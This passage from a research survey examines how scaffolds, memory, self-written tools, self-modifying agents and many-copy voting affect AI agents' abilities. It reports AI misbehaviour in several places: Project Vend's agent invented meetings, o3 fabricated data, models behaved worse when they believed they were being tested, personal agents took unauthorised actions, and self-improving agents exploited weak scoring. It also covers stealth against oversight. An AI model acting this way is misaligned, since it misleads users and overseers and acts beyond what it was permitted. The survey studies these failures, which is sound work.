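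Zhao instead proposes running the same task twice. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two runs of one-hour tasks should both succeed about as often as one run of two-hour tasks, since each involves two hours of exposure to failure. For five leading models in METR's first data release, pairs of runs succeeded more often than that, which suggests a rising failure rate. But the result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, including that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued. In the newer release, it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. Two runs of the same task may also have the same outcome simply because an agent can do some tasks and not others. For now, a constant rate is a useful first approximation, and experiments that lengthen the same task, as Sinha and colleagues did, are better evidence of what happens during a long task.

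### Runs of many hours

Developers have nevertheless built scaffolds that keep agents working for hours. In 2026, Anthropic described one for building whole applications, with a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator that clicks through the running program as a user would. In the version for Claude Opus 4.5, the generator worked on one feature at a time. For each feature, the generator and evaluator first agreed on what would count as finished. If the result failed any criterion, the evaluator sent it back with detailed feedback.

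The engineer who built this system compared it with a single agent by asking each for a program to make retro video games. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reports that the single agent took 20 minutes and $9, and its game did not respond to the controls. The full scaffold took 6 hours and $200, and its game was playable, though rough. The comparison used only one prompt, and the scaffold's own designer judged the results. The single agent also did not get $200 worth of further attempts, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of organising the work from the benefit of spending more on it.

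Gertler and colleagues also describe a product that an OpenAI team built with agents. Its code reached about a million lines, none of them written by hand. Progress was slow at first because the agent lacked the tools and structure it needed. The size of the code shows how much agents can produce in a well-prepared project, but not how long an agent can work without help.

Hours of running time don't show this directly either. In Anthropic's web page design experiments, runs of up to four hours had only 5 to 15 rounds of writing and criticism, and each round was slow partly because the evaluator had to move around the page. In a more impressive later run with Claude Opus 4.6, the generator worked coherently for over two hours on a music production program without having the work divided into features. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found important parts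 missing, and after a round of corrections the record button switched on and off without recording any sound.

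## What memory and tools tell a model about its situation

When an agent runs for weeks, its scaffold has to keep most of the record in external memory and select what to bring back into the context window. The model can learn facts about its own situation, such as today's date or what it did yesterday, only if a program puts them in its context window or gives it a tool to look them up.

### How a fact gets into the context window

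Suppose a customer tells a shopkeeping agent on Monday that she will pay on Friday. Either the model calls a note-taking tool or a separate program picks out the promise, and the scaffold saves it as a line in a file or database. When the customer writes again on Friday, the scaffold searches its records for entries related to her message and copies the best matches into the prompt, where the model reads them like any other text.

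*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents the path from past interactions to an agent's action as H → M → M′ → a. H is the full history of interactions, M is what the scaffold stores, M′ is the part it retrieves for the current request, and a is the agent's action. A fact can be lost at any of these steps.

Storage can be very simple. AAIF's *Agent memory* describes one system that keeps plain text files with a searchable index, so people can work with the same notes as the agent. Choosing what to retrieve is harder. Druga (2026), in *Memory Harnesses for Long-Running Research Agents*, found that ranking memories well mattered more than switching recall on, and that an agent could still give a wrong answer when it had the correct evidence.

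A note in the prompt is ordinary text, and the wording around it affects how much weight the model gives it. A prompt template in *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for the risks of agents' memories going wrong, puts the retrieved memories in a labelled block directly above the user's request and tells the model that they come from trusted experts and that it should generally follow them. Without that statement, the model would presumably give the same notes less weight.

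Ordinary deployments supply a good deal of information about the agent's situation, mostly so that the agent can do its job:

| Fact | How it usually arrives |
|---|---|
| Date and time | A line in the prompt, or a shell command |
| The model's name and role | Standing instructions |
| Permissions | Standing instructions, or an error when the scaffold blocks an action |
| Past actions | The conversation so far, or notes from earlier sessions |
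| People involved | Names on messages, or customer records |
| Monitoring | Instructions that mention reviewers, or log files the agent can open |

A programmer could add most of this information in an afternoon, and even a weak model would receive it. If situational awareness meant only having such facts, a scaffold could give it to almost any model.

### Having a fact and using it

An agent also has to recognise that a fact matters to its task and act on it. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) includes inference and action in situational awareness, along with knowledge. A well-built scaffold can guarantee that the relevant text is in the context window, but recognising its relevance and acting on it usually depend on the model.

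In February 2026, METR ran GPT-5 in the Codex scaffold on its time-horizon tasks. The evaluation was fully automatic and nobody was reading along. METR had also modified the scaffold to report how many tokens the agent had left. Yet at the end of many runs, GPT-5 wrote a short report on its work and offered the user more help, such as committing the changes to the project's version history. METR took this as a sign of "somewhat poor situational awareness".

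That reading is plausible, but the polite offer at the end may instead be a habit from training, since people mostly use Codex interactively. GPT-5 might have failed to notice that no human had replied, or it might have noticed and written its usual ending anyway. The transcripts alone don't show which happened, but asking the model at that point whether anyone was there would have helped.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, did test knowing and acting separately, though for a narrower kind of self-knowledge. They gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. Some needed outside tools, while others, such as translation, the models could do unaided. In one test, the model only had to name the tools it would need. In the other, it did the task with tools available, and they recorded which ones it called.

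On the tasks that needed no tool, GPT-5 correctly answered that it needed none 94% of the time but refrained from using one only 59% of the time. On at least 35% of these tasks, it therefore called a tool that it had said was unnecessary. GPT-4o answered correctly on only 24% of the tasks but refrained on 46%, so good behaviour does not prove that a model understands its situation. Recognising that no tool is needed and refraining from using one are separate abilities, although some of the unneeded calls may have been sensible double-checking, which the scoring counts as an error.

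### Tests of situational awareness

The best-known early test is the Situational Awareness Dataset from 2024, which has over 13,000 questions in seven categories and relies on question answering and instruction following. Newer tests put an agent in a working environment and measure whether it discovers and uses information about its own circumstances.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results on eleven such tests. In one, called Max Tokens, a configuration file severely limits how much text the agent can produce at a time, but the task requires a longer answer. The agent can succeed only if it notices the limit, finds the file and changes its own settings. Google DeepMind ran each test 50 times, using a scaffold that made the model review its recent observations and check its strategy before every tool call. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven.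 Overall, it did about as well as the earlier Gemini 2.5 models, with notable gains on two tests.

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported a success rate of almost 100% on Max Tokens and two other tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. The model was still inconsistent on the rest, and Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the alert threshold, the level at which the company looks more closely at the risk. The company tested it in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation per answer, and mentions no change to the scaffold, so better training or more computation probably explains the gain. An agent can evidently go from unreliable to almost perfect on such a test within one model update.

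The tests cover less than an agent may know in deployment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines situational awareness as the ability to "discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting", so the tests leave some details for the agent to discover. In a real deployment, the company may put those details in the prompt. In an easier version of Max Tokens, the prompt told Gemini 3 Pro to edit the configuration file. The model understood the task and remarked that this was probably a test of whether it could modify its own constraints. A low score on the harder version therefore does not show that a deployed agent would lack the information.

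A model that discovers a fact about its situation may also draw the wrong conclusion from it. In another test, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a faulty calculator. The model noticed that the results were strange, but reasoned that in such environments it should stick with the tool provided, because whoever checked the answers might expect the calculator's odd results. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes a similar pattern in tests of Gemini. The model sometimes noticed that a scenario was contrived but mistook an alignment test for a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. In some cases this made the undesired action more likely, so awareness of testing does not always produce good behaviour.

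The framework treats situational awareness as dangerous mainly when combined with stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. This resembles the first premise of the scaffold argument, with stealth in place of long-horizon agency. Gemini 3 Pro solved only one of the four stealth tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well.

### Project Vend

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent depended on notes for weeks at a time. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Futurism, the instructions told the model that it owned a vending machine and should make a profit. The agent, called Claudius, could search the web, set prices, message customers and request restocking. It also had tools for keeping notes, because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context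 window.

Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked. An employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly all its customers worked there. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end the codes, but within days it was offering them again. Another customer pointed out that its $3 Coke Zero stood next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free, but Claudius did not change its approach. In both cases the model had the relevant fact, at least for a while.

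On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist, and responded with annoyance when a real employee pointed this out. It then claimed to have visited the Simpsons' address in person to sign a contract. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees reminded it that it was a language model, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes later described a nonexistent meeting with that team, at which it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke.

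External memory is therefore no more trustworthy than whatever writes to it. A false note saved in one session can look exactly like a true one in a later session. As part of the setup, Anthropic had also told Claudius that it was using email when it was really using Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

Anthropic thought that more scaffolding would fix many of these problems. Its second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a phase in which Claudius had customer records, reminders, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and considered this one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared in this phase.

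Claudius was still gullible. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. It offered someone a job guarding the shop for less than the minimum wage. During a vote on a name for a second agent, meant to act as its chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed one proposal. Claudius accepted the claim and ended up announcing that a staff member named Mihir was the company's actual chief executive.

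The new manager was not very successful either. Discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic introduced it, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic notes that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both agents ran on the same model.

Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the scaffold, because the model also changed, with Claudius running on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 in the second phase, and employees had grown tired of pestering it for discounts. The kinds of failure do suggest where the tools helped. Showing the purchase price next to an item directly addresses selling at a loss, because it gives Claudius the number it was missing. Deciding whether to believe a customer takes judgment, which Claudius still lacked with a better scaffold and a better model.

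### The AI Village

The AI Village varied the model more than the scaffold. From April to December 2025, AI Digest ran 19 leading models as agents, each with its own computer, internet access, persistent memory and a place in a group chat. The agents pursued 16 open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the agents raised about $2,000 and organised an event in a park that 23 people attended.

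Memory kept the agents going from one day to the next, but it also preserved their mistakes. OpenAI's o3 would make up plausible placeholder data when it could not find the real thing, and later forget that it was made up. On one occasion it invented a list of 93 contacts. The other agents accepted that the list existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept recording errors in the programs it used, and seems to have come to expect them, so that when it clicked in the wrong place it blamed the software. It spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped. (A later section discusses how memory can change an agent's behaviour over time.)

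In early 2025 the agents occasionally thought they were human and planned to attend their own events. By the end of the year they more often assumed they were in training or an evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro correctly stated that it was day 274 of the project and 31 December 2025, but added "in this simulation". The scaffold had evidently given the model the date. But agents in the Village were emailing real people, some of whom regarded the emails as spam, and an agent that thinks it is in a simulation may take less care over the emails it sends.

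Newer models did better. GPT-5.2 did not show o3's habit of abandoning its goals to work on spreadsheets, and Gemini 3 Pro got through setbacks that would have made Gemini 2.5 Pro give up. When the agents had to build a digital museum, Claude Opus 4.5 produced 18 exhibits and Claude Sonnet 3.7 produced 8. Sonnet 3.7's longer record in the Village, built up over months, did not make up for its being the older model.

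This suggests that the model mattered more than its memory, but the Village was not a controlled experiment. The goals and guidance changed during the year, and each model had only one instance with one memory. As Tekofsky points out, a fresh copy of Gemini might never have decided that its computer was broken.

### Personal agents that remember too much

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence about memory in their work on personal agents, which handle a user's messages, purchases and appointments over months. In one scenario, the agent offers to decline all future sales pitches without asking the user. She agrees in one version of the history and changes the subject in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it if she agreed and ask her if she didn't.

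The researchers built 160 scenarios of this sort and scored a pair of histories as correct only if the agent did the right thing in both. They tested lightweight models from four developers. The models scored between 0 and 0.10 with no memory, and between 0.03 and 0.14 with the complete history in the prompt. The best score with any of four memory systems was 0.23. An agent that chose at random between acting and asking would score 0.25.

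The table gives the share of the agents' errors that occurred at each stage, leaving out cases where the agent acted without evidence or the cause was unclear.

| What the agent had | Lost when writing | Lost when retrieving | Wrong action despite the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete history | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% |
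| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% |

The memory systems often fail to deliver the information, so a scaffold guarantees delivery only if it is well built. Agents still made errors when the complete history was available, mostly because they had the user's answer but did not act on it.

Memory can even do harm. Chen and colleagues tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with their own memory systems. With Qwen, one of the light models, the agents carried out more of the proposals that the user had ignored when memory was on. The share rose by 14 percentage points in Hermes and 11 in OpenJarvis. The way the agents stored proposals helps to explain this. When they kept one that the user never accepted, they filed it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86–100% of cases, so the record no longer showed where the content came from, as with o3's placeholder data.

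DeepSeek's score rose to 0.43 when the researchers stated explicitly whether the user had accepted each proposal, and to 0.73 when the model also reasoned before acting. With reasoning but no such label, it scored only 0.07. A scaffold can therefore make a fact much easier to use by storing what a statement means as well as its wording, and the model benefits more if it reasons first. The tests used lighter models and invented conversations, and stronger models might need less help.

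The other change moved part of the decision from the model to a program. The researchers added a ledger of who had agreed to what, and the program checked it before any consequential action. With Qwen and the LangMem memory system, the rate of unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8%. The agent as a whole behaved as if the model had become more perceptive, although the model itself was no more perceptive than before.

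Agents in the AI Village arrived at a similar arrangement in May 2026, when AI Digest asked them to spend a day improving their memories. Claude Opus 4.7 reported that it had sent duplicate feedback to other agents despite a rule in its memory that should have prevented this. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 then wrote a script to block duplicate messages, an early example of the self-made tools discussed in the next section. This account comes from AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), a summary by another Claude model that may contain errors but quotes the agents' messages at length.

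A check of this kind works whether or not the model infers why a fact matters, but it covers only the actions its author anticipated. If an employee told a shopkeeping agent a story about a departmental vote, the agent would have to rely on the model again.

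## Models that write their own tools, skills and memory

Models can write things that last beyond a single call, such as a tool for one type of problem, a library of programs that build on one another, a list of lessons from past attempts, or new code for the scaffold itself. These additions let an agent do something it could not do before, or do it more reliably, without any change to the model's weights. For example, the script that GPT-5.5 wrote in the AI Village can block duplicate messages whenever it runs. If such additions kept building on each other, a fixed model might eventually cross a threshold that was far beyond it at the start. Whether they do depends on how well the model writes them and on whether anything catches the bad ones.

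### Voyager's skill library

In Minecraft, the game that Voyager plays, players gather materials and craft them into better and better tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, describe how they built the agent around GPT-4 without changing the model's weights. It works roughly like this:

```
library = empty
repeat:
    task = propose(goal, current state, past successes and failures)
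    skills = the five stored programs that best match the task
    feedback = none
    up to four times:
        program = write_code(task, skills, current state, feedback)
        result = run(program)
        passed, critique = verify(task, current state)
        if passed: store program under a description; leave inner loop
        feedback = program + result + critique
```

GPT-4 proposes a task based on the agent's inventory, surroundings, health and record so far. Its prompt sets the goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible, but rules out tasks that are still too hard. GPT-4 then writes a short program from basic commands that the researchers supplied. Running the program might return an error or a message that the agent needs seven more iron ingots. When GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which does not exist in the game, the error led it to make a wooden axe instead.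 A separate GPT-4 call judges whether the agent has completed the task and, if not, suggests what to change. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

The scaffold stores each passing program in the library. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a description of the program, and the scaffold converts the description into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a new task, the scaffold retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match best, and GPT-4 can call them from its next program. A program that crafts a shovel might call an older one that makes sticks, so the agent does not have to work out how to make sticks again.

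Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, about 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. The researchers had to adapt those agents to Minecraft themselves, so the tests that removed parts of Voyager are more informative. Voyager found 73% fewer items without the verification step and 93% fewer when tasks came in a random order. Without the library, it reached stone tools about as quickly, but its progress tended to level off later. It took 29 rounds to reach iron tools instead of 21, and it never reached diamond. The full version reached diamond in only one run out of three, so the diamond result is weak evidence that the library helps.

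Wang and colleagues also moved the agent to a new world, emptied its inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. With the library, Voyager succeeded every time and needed about 19 rounds on average. Without it, Voyager succeeded 11 times out of 12 and needed about 30. The library therefore reduced the work needed but added little to what the agent could eventually do. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library, so the skills were of some use in a different scaffold.

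The choice of model mattered more than the library. When GPT-3.5 wrote the programs, the agent found less than a fifth as many items, even though the rest of the scaffold was unchanged.

### Tools that one model writes for another

A weak model may be able to use a program that a stronger one wrote. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, tested this on six types of reasoning problem. GPT-4 read three solved examples of a type and wrote a general Python function for it. GPT-4 then turned three more examples into test calls. If these passed, the scaffold packaged the function with the test calls as examples of how to use it. GPT-3.5 read the package and only had to translate each new problem into a function call. To schedule a meeting, for example, it would list when each person was free, and the function would find the overlap.

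The table shows the percentage of problems each arrangement solved. The last column shows how many times out of five GPT-3.5 wrote a tool that passed the tests.

| Problem | GPT-3.5, no tool | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4, no tool | Tools GPT-3.5 could write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects from clues | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100 | 0 |
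| Closing open brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 5 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 5 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9 | 100 | 55.6 | 0 |

Neither model could solve any of the remainder problems in text, but both, including the weaker one, could write a function that solved them. So each model gave itself an ability it lacked when limited to a single answer. On the three problem types where GPT-3.5 failed to write a tool, most of its functions were too specific and worked only on the examples it had seen.

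Using a tool also takes some ability. Cai and colleagues gave the same GPT-4 tools to older and smaller models, and the smallest scheduled no meetings correctly. GPT-3.5 could use the tools well enough, and at the time it cost less than a fifteenth as much per call as GPT-4. Someone with brief access to a strong model could therefore use it to write tools that let a cheaper model perform as well. But a function can do the difficult part only because all six problems have a fixed form and a known solution method. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 GPT-4's written reasoning instead of a function, it did no better than with reasoning written by people, and sometimes did worse.

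### Lessons in ordinary language

An agent can also write advice for its later attempts. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, a system in which one call to the model attempts a task, a second examines the attempt for lessons, and a third turns the lessons into short notes. Ordinary code merges the notes into a growing list and removes duplicates. Each note has a count of how often it proved helpful or harmful, and the agent reads the list before its next attempt.

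Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated applications such as email. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% in a ReAct loop without ACE. The average rose to 59.4% when ACE drew lessons from training tasks with known answers, and to 57.2% when it had only the results of running its own code. The same model filled all three roles in ACE, so the improvement did not come from a stronger model.

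Making small additions to the notes was much safer than rewriting them. In an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model rewrote all its notes at every step. By step 60 the notes had reached 18,282 tokens, and the agent scored 66.7% with them. The next rewrite shrank them to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

Notes can also do harm when they are full of mistakes. On FiNER, a test of labelling items in financial documents, DeepSeek scored 70.7% with no notes and 78.3% with notes based on correct answers. When it had to learn as it went without being able to check its answers, it scored 67.3%. Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered scores on both financial benchmarks under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues explain that misleading signals can pollute the notes, much as o3's invented contacts did in the AI Village. However, ACE improved the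 other financial benchmark even without correct answers. An agent can evidently tolerate some wrong notes, since in further tests with deliberately bad lessons, ACE stayed above the original model unless every update was adversarial.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Writing tools and notes doesn't change an agent's control loop. A more ambitious approach lets agents design the scaffold itself. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), an agent writes new agents, tests them and uses the results to write better ones, but its own design stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine has each agent modify its own code, so the designer can improve too.

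The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (a different Zhang and Hu from those behind ACE), therefore replaced the proof with a test. They began with one simple agent, which had a command line and a basic file editor, and repeated these steps 80 times:

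1. The search program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The search program tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

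The archive lets the search recover from bad changes and build on unpromising ones. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. When the researchers kept only the latest working agent, one poor change made every later improvement harder.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate on a set of solvable SWE-bench tasks rose from 20% to 50%. A second run raised the rate on Polyglot, which has programming tasks in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents could view selected lines of a file, replace specific pieces of text, and make several attempts and choose between them. People had already built the first two abilities into SWE-agent, so part of the gain came from rediscovering known techniques after a deliberately basic start. The SWE-bench result was about as good as that of the best open, human-designed scaffold checked by the benchmark's maintainers, but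 worse than those of companies' private scaffolds.

Selecting agents by score may also have inflated the results. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. The highest scorer among many agents will owe part of its score to luck, and the 50% on SWE-bench also comes from tasks used in the search.

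One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, incurred significant fees for using the models. They ran everything in isolated environments and found no sign of harmful behaviour. (A later section discusses whether agents that modify themselves drift away from safe behaviour.)

Later systems vary the search. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Live-SWE-Agent skips the long search and changes its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while it works on a task.

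### Whether improvements carry over

The Darwin Gödel Machine's changes to its scaffold also helped models other than the one it evolved with, which makes them more relevant outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues put other models into the agent that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks in the starting agent and 59.5% in the evolved one, while OpenAI's o3-mini improved from 23% to 33%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was about four times as large in percentage points, so how much a scaffold adds depends on the model that uses it.

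In these figures, an older model in a good scaffold beat a newer model in a simple one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50% in the evolved agent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% in the starting agent. But 3.7 was only one version newer, and it outscored 3.5 when both used the evolved agent.

Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent improved less on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%. Polyglot tasks mostly involve a single file, so the search may have been less likely to find features that help with larger projects.

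Meta-Harness, a method from 2026, gives the job of rewriting to a separate coding agent. This agent can open the code of every earlier scaffold, along with its scores and full records of what happened when it ran, to work out why it failed. The search then tests the revised scaffold and keeps the results for the next round. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, used the method to produce one scaffold for three prediction tasks: diagnosing illnesses from symptoms, naming the charges in Chinese criminal cases and predicting the ingredients of chemical reactions. With GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, it raised accuracy on the legal task by 25 percentage points. On three datasets that the search had not used, it produced only small gains on two and none on the third. This scaffold mainly selected useful examples to put in the prompt, and such choices probably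 depend more on the task than a better file editor does. (Kim and colleagues were chiefly interested in whether optimised scaffolds solve harder tasks, which a later section takes up.)

### Changing the weights as well

All of these systems leave the model unchanged. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent change both the scaffold and the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly rewrote the scaffold around the open model gpt-oss-120b until progress stalled. It then chose a training method and used it to adjust a small set of weights added to the model. The table gives the scores at each stage, and higher is better in every row.

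| Task | First scaffold | Best scaffold, original weights | Scaffold and weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing a fast program for a graphics chip | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Cleaning noisy data on gene activity | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Changes to the scaffold accounted for most of the improvement on two tasks but almost none on the graphics program, which training made about 12 times faster. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that a scaffold shapes how an agent searches and acts, while training gives it knowledge of the field that a scaffold cannot provide.

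Their evidence does not fully support that claim. On the legal task, the training scored the model's attempts on the same test cases that produced the final result, so 70.1% is probably too high. They also did not try training without first changing the scaffold, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In the gene task, the trained model added two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative ones. The scaffold search had never found this step, but any programmer could have written it into the scaffold. The graphics program is the more convincing example, because it needed detailed knowledge of a particular chip and the scaffold search had barely improved it.

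SIA also shows that a model's weights may not stay fixed after release. Anyone who can download them can run a loop that improves both the weights and the scaffold, although training takes far more computing power than editing a prompt.

### Whether the growth compounds

Growth compounds if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. The best evidence for this comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues had the starting agent design every new agent, as ADAS does. Scores rose in the early rounds, but the gains quickly tapered off. Agents that modified themselves kept improving, apparently because getting better at programming made them better at reprogramming themselves. But the run lasted only 80 rounds, and Zhang and colleagues do not know whether a longer one would have continued to improve. They also did not let the agents change the rules for choosing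 agents.

In other results, the gains seem to level off. ACE gained 14.4 percentage points from one pass through the AppWorld training tasks, and only 17 when allowed up to five passes. SIA's scaffold changes stopped helping on all three tasks. Hebbar and colleagues note that the changes agents make to scaffolds tend to be good software engineering, such as reading outputs correctly and retrying after errors. There are a limited number of these fixes, and once they are made, the remaining failures come from the model. Zhang and colleagues accept that the model limits what their system can achieve.

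On this evidence, a model can keep building on its own improvements for a while if it starts in a poor scaffold and can already program competently. GPT-3.5 did badly in Voyager and could write only half the tools in the six reasoning tasks, so a weak model gains much less.

### Why every step needs a reliable test

A faulty program does more damage in a library than in a single answer, because later programs may depend on it. Suppose a share g of the programs a model writes are correct, and its test accepts 90% of the correct ones and a share b of the faulty ones. The share of the library that is correct is then

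0.9g / (0.9g + (1 − g)b).

If half the programs a model writes are correct, and the test accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the faulty ones, then 90% of the library is correct. When a new program calls five stored ones, the chance that all five work is 59%. If the test accepts half the faulty programs instead, only 64% of the library is correct, and the chance falls to 11%.

Harder tasks have a similar effect even if the test stays the same. Suppose the model now gets only one program in ten right. The test that kept the library 90% correct will then add as many faulty programs as good ones, and the chance that five of these new entries all work is only 3%. An agent's growth could therefore stall as it moves on to harder work. This may partly explain why Voyager did so badly with tasks in a random order. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, since an agent may notice a faulty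 program when it fails in use. ACE's counts of helpful and harmful notes serve this purpose.

The test itself may be wrong. Voyager's verifier sometimes failed to recognise spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. Rejecting a good program in this way is less harmful than accepting a bad one. An agent that makes thousands of changes to raise a score will tend to find any weakness in the scoring. Hebbar and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem for SIA, whose scaffold and weights both adapt to the same test and may do well on it while being fragile elsewhere.

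Programming and Minecraft are favourable settings because an agent can run the code or look in its inventory and get an answer within seconds. A shopkeeping agent like Claudius would have no such check on whether a customer had told the truth. If it wrote a lesson about whom to trust, it might not find out for weeks that the lesson was wrong.

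## Whether many copies of a weak model make a stronger system

A developer can run many copies of an agent at once instead of improving its tools or notes. This takes little skill and mostly costs money. The copies can all attempt the same task, vote on an answer, or divide a large job. If these methods worked well enough, someone could build a dangerous system from models that are too weak to raise concern individually.

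### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 0.02, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 100 attempts include a success about 87% of the time.

This helps only if something can pick out the correct answer. A password either opens an account or doesn't, and a program passes its tests or fails them, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer along with a share f of the wrong ones, and the scaffold submits the first answer that the checker accepts. That answer is correct with probability

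p / (p + (1 − p)f).

For the model with p = 0.02, an accepted answer is correct 95% of the time if the checker accepts one in 1,000 wrong answers, 67% if it accepts one in 100, and 29% if it accepts one in 20. More attempts do not improve these figures, because they produce more wrong answers along with the right ones. A model that is right half the time reaches 95% even with the worst of these checkers. A weak model therefore needs a much better checker than a strong model does, and may not be able to serve as that checker itself.

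The 2% may also be an average over very different problems. If the model solves half of them 4% of the time and the other half never, 100 attempts succeed on about 49% of the problems instead of 87%. (A later section uses repeated attempts to ask whether a scaffold extends the range of problems a model can solve.)

Within these limits, extra computation can make up for a smaller model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that a Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a technique that uses more computation for each answer. They also note that extra computation of this kind did little for earlier models and became worthwhile only after developers trained models to reason at length, so the method needs a model that is already fairly good.

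### Votes and shared mistakes

When nobody can check the answers, the scaffold can use the answer that most copies give. On a yes-or-no question, a majority of five independent copies is right about 68% of the time if each copy is right 60% of the time. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, so voting is less accurate than using a single copy. Adding copies strengthens both effects, and with 101 copies the figures are about 98% and 2%.

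Copies of one model are not independent, however. They have the same weights and tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose each copy is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions, which make up 60% of the total, and 15% of the time on the rest, which contain some trap. Each copy is still right 60% of the time overall. But a vote of five gets about 99% of the ordinary questions and 3% of the trap questions right, or 61% overall. Voting therefore adds less than one point instead of eight, and a vote of a thousand copies would do no better.

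Voting among copies of a model selects the answer the model gives most often, so it corrects random errors but not misconceptions. On a question with many possible answers, voting can select the correct one even if the model gives it less than half the time, as long as its wrong answers are scattered enough that none is more common.

Letting the copies talk to one another can make their mistakes more alike. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which the agents criticised each other's views, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

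### MAKER and the million-step puzzle

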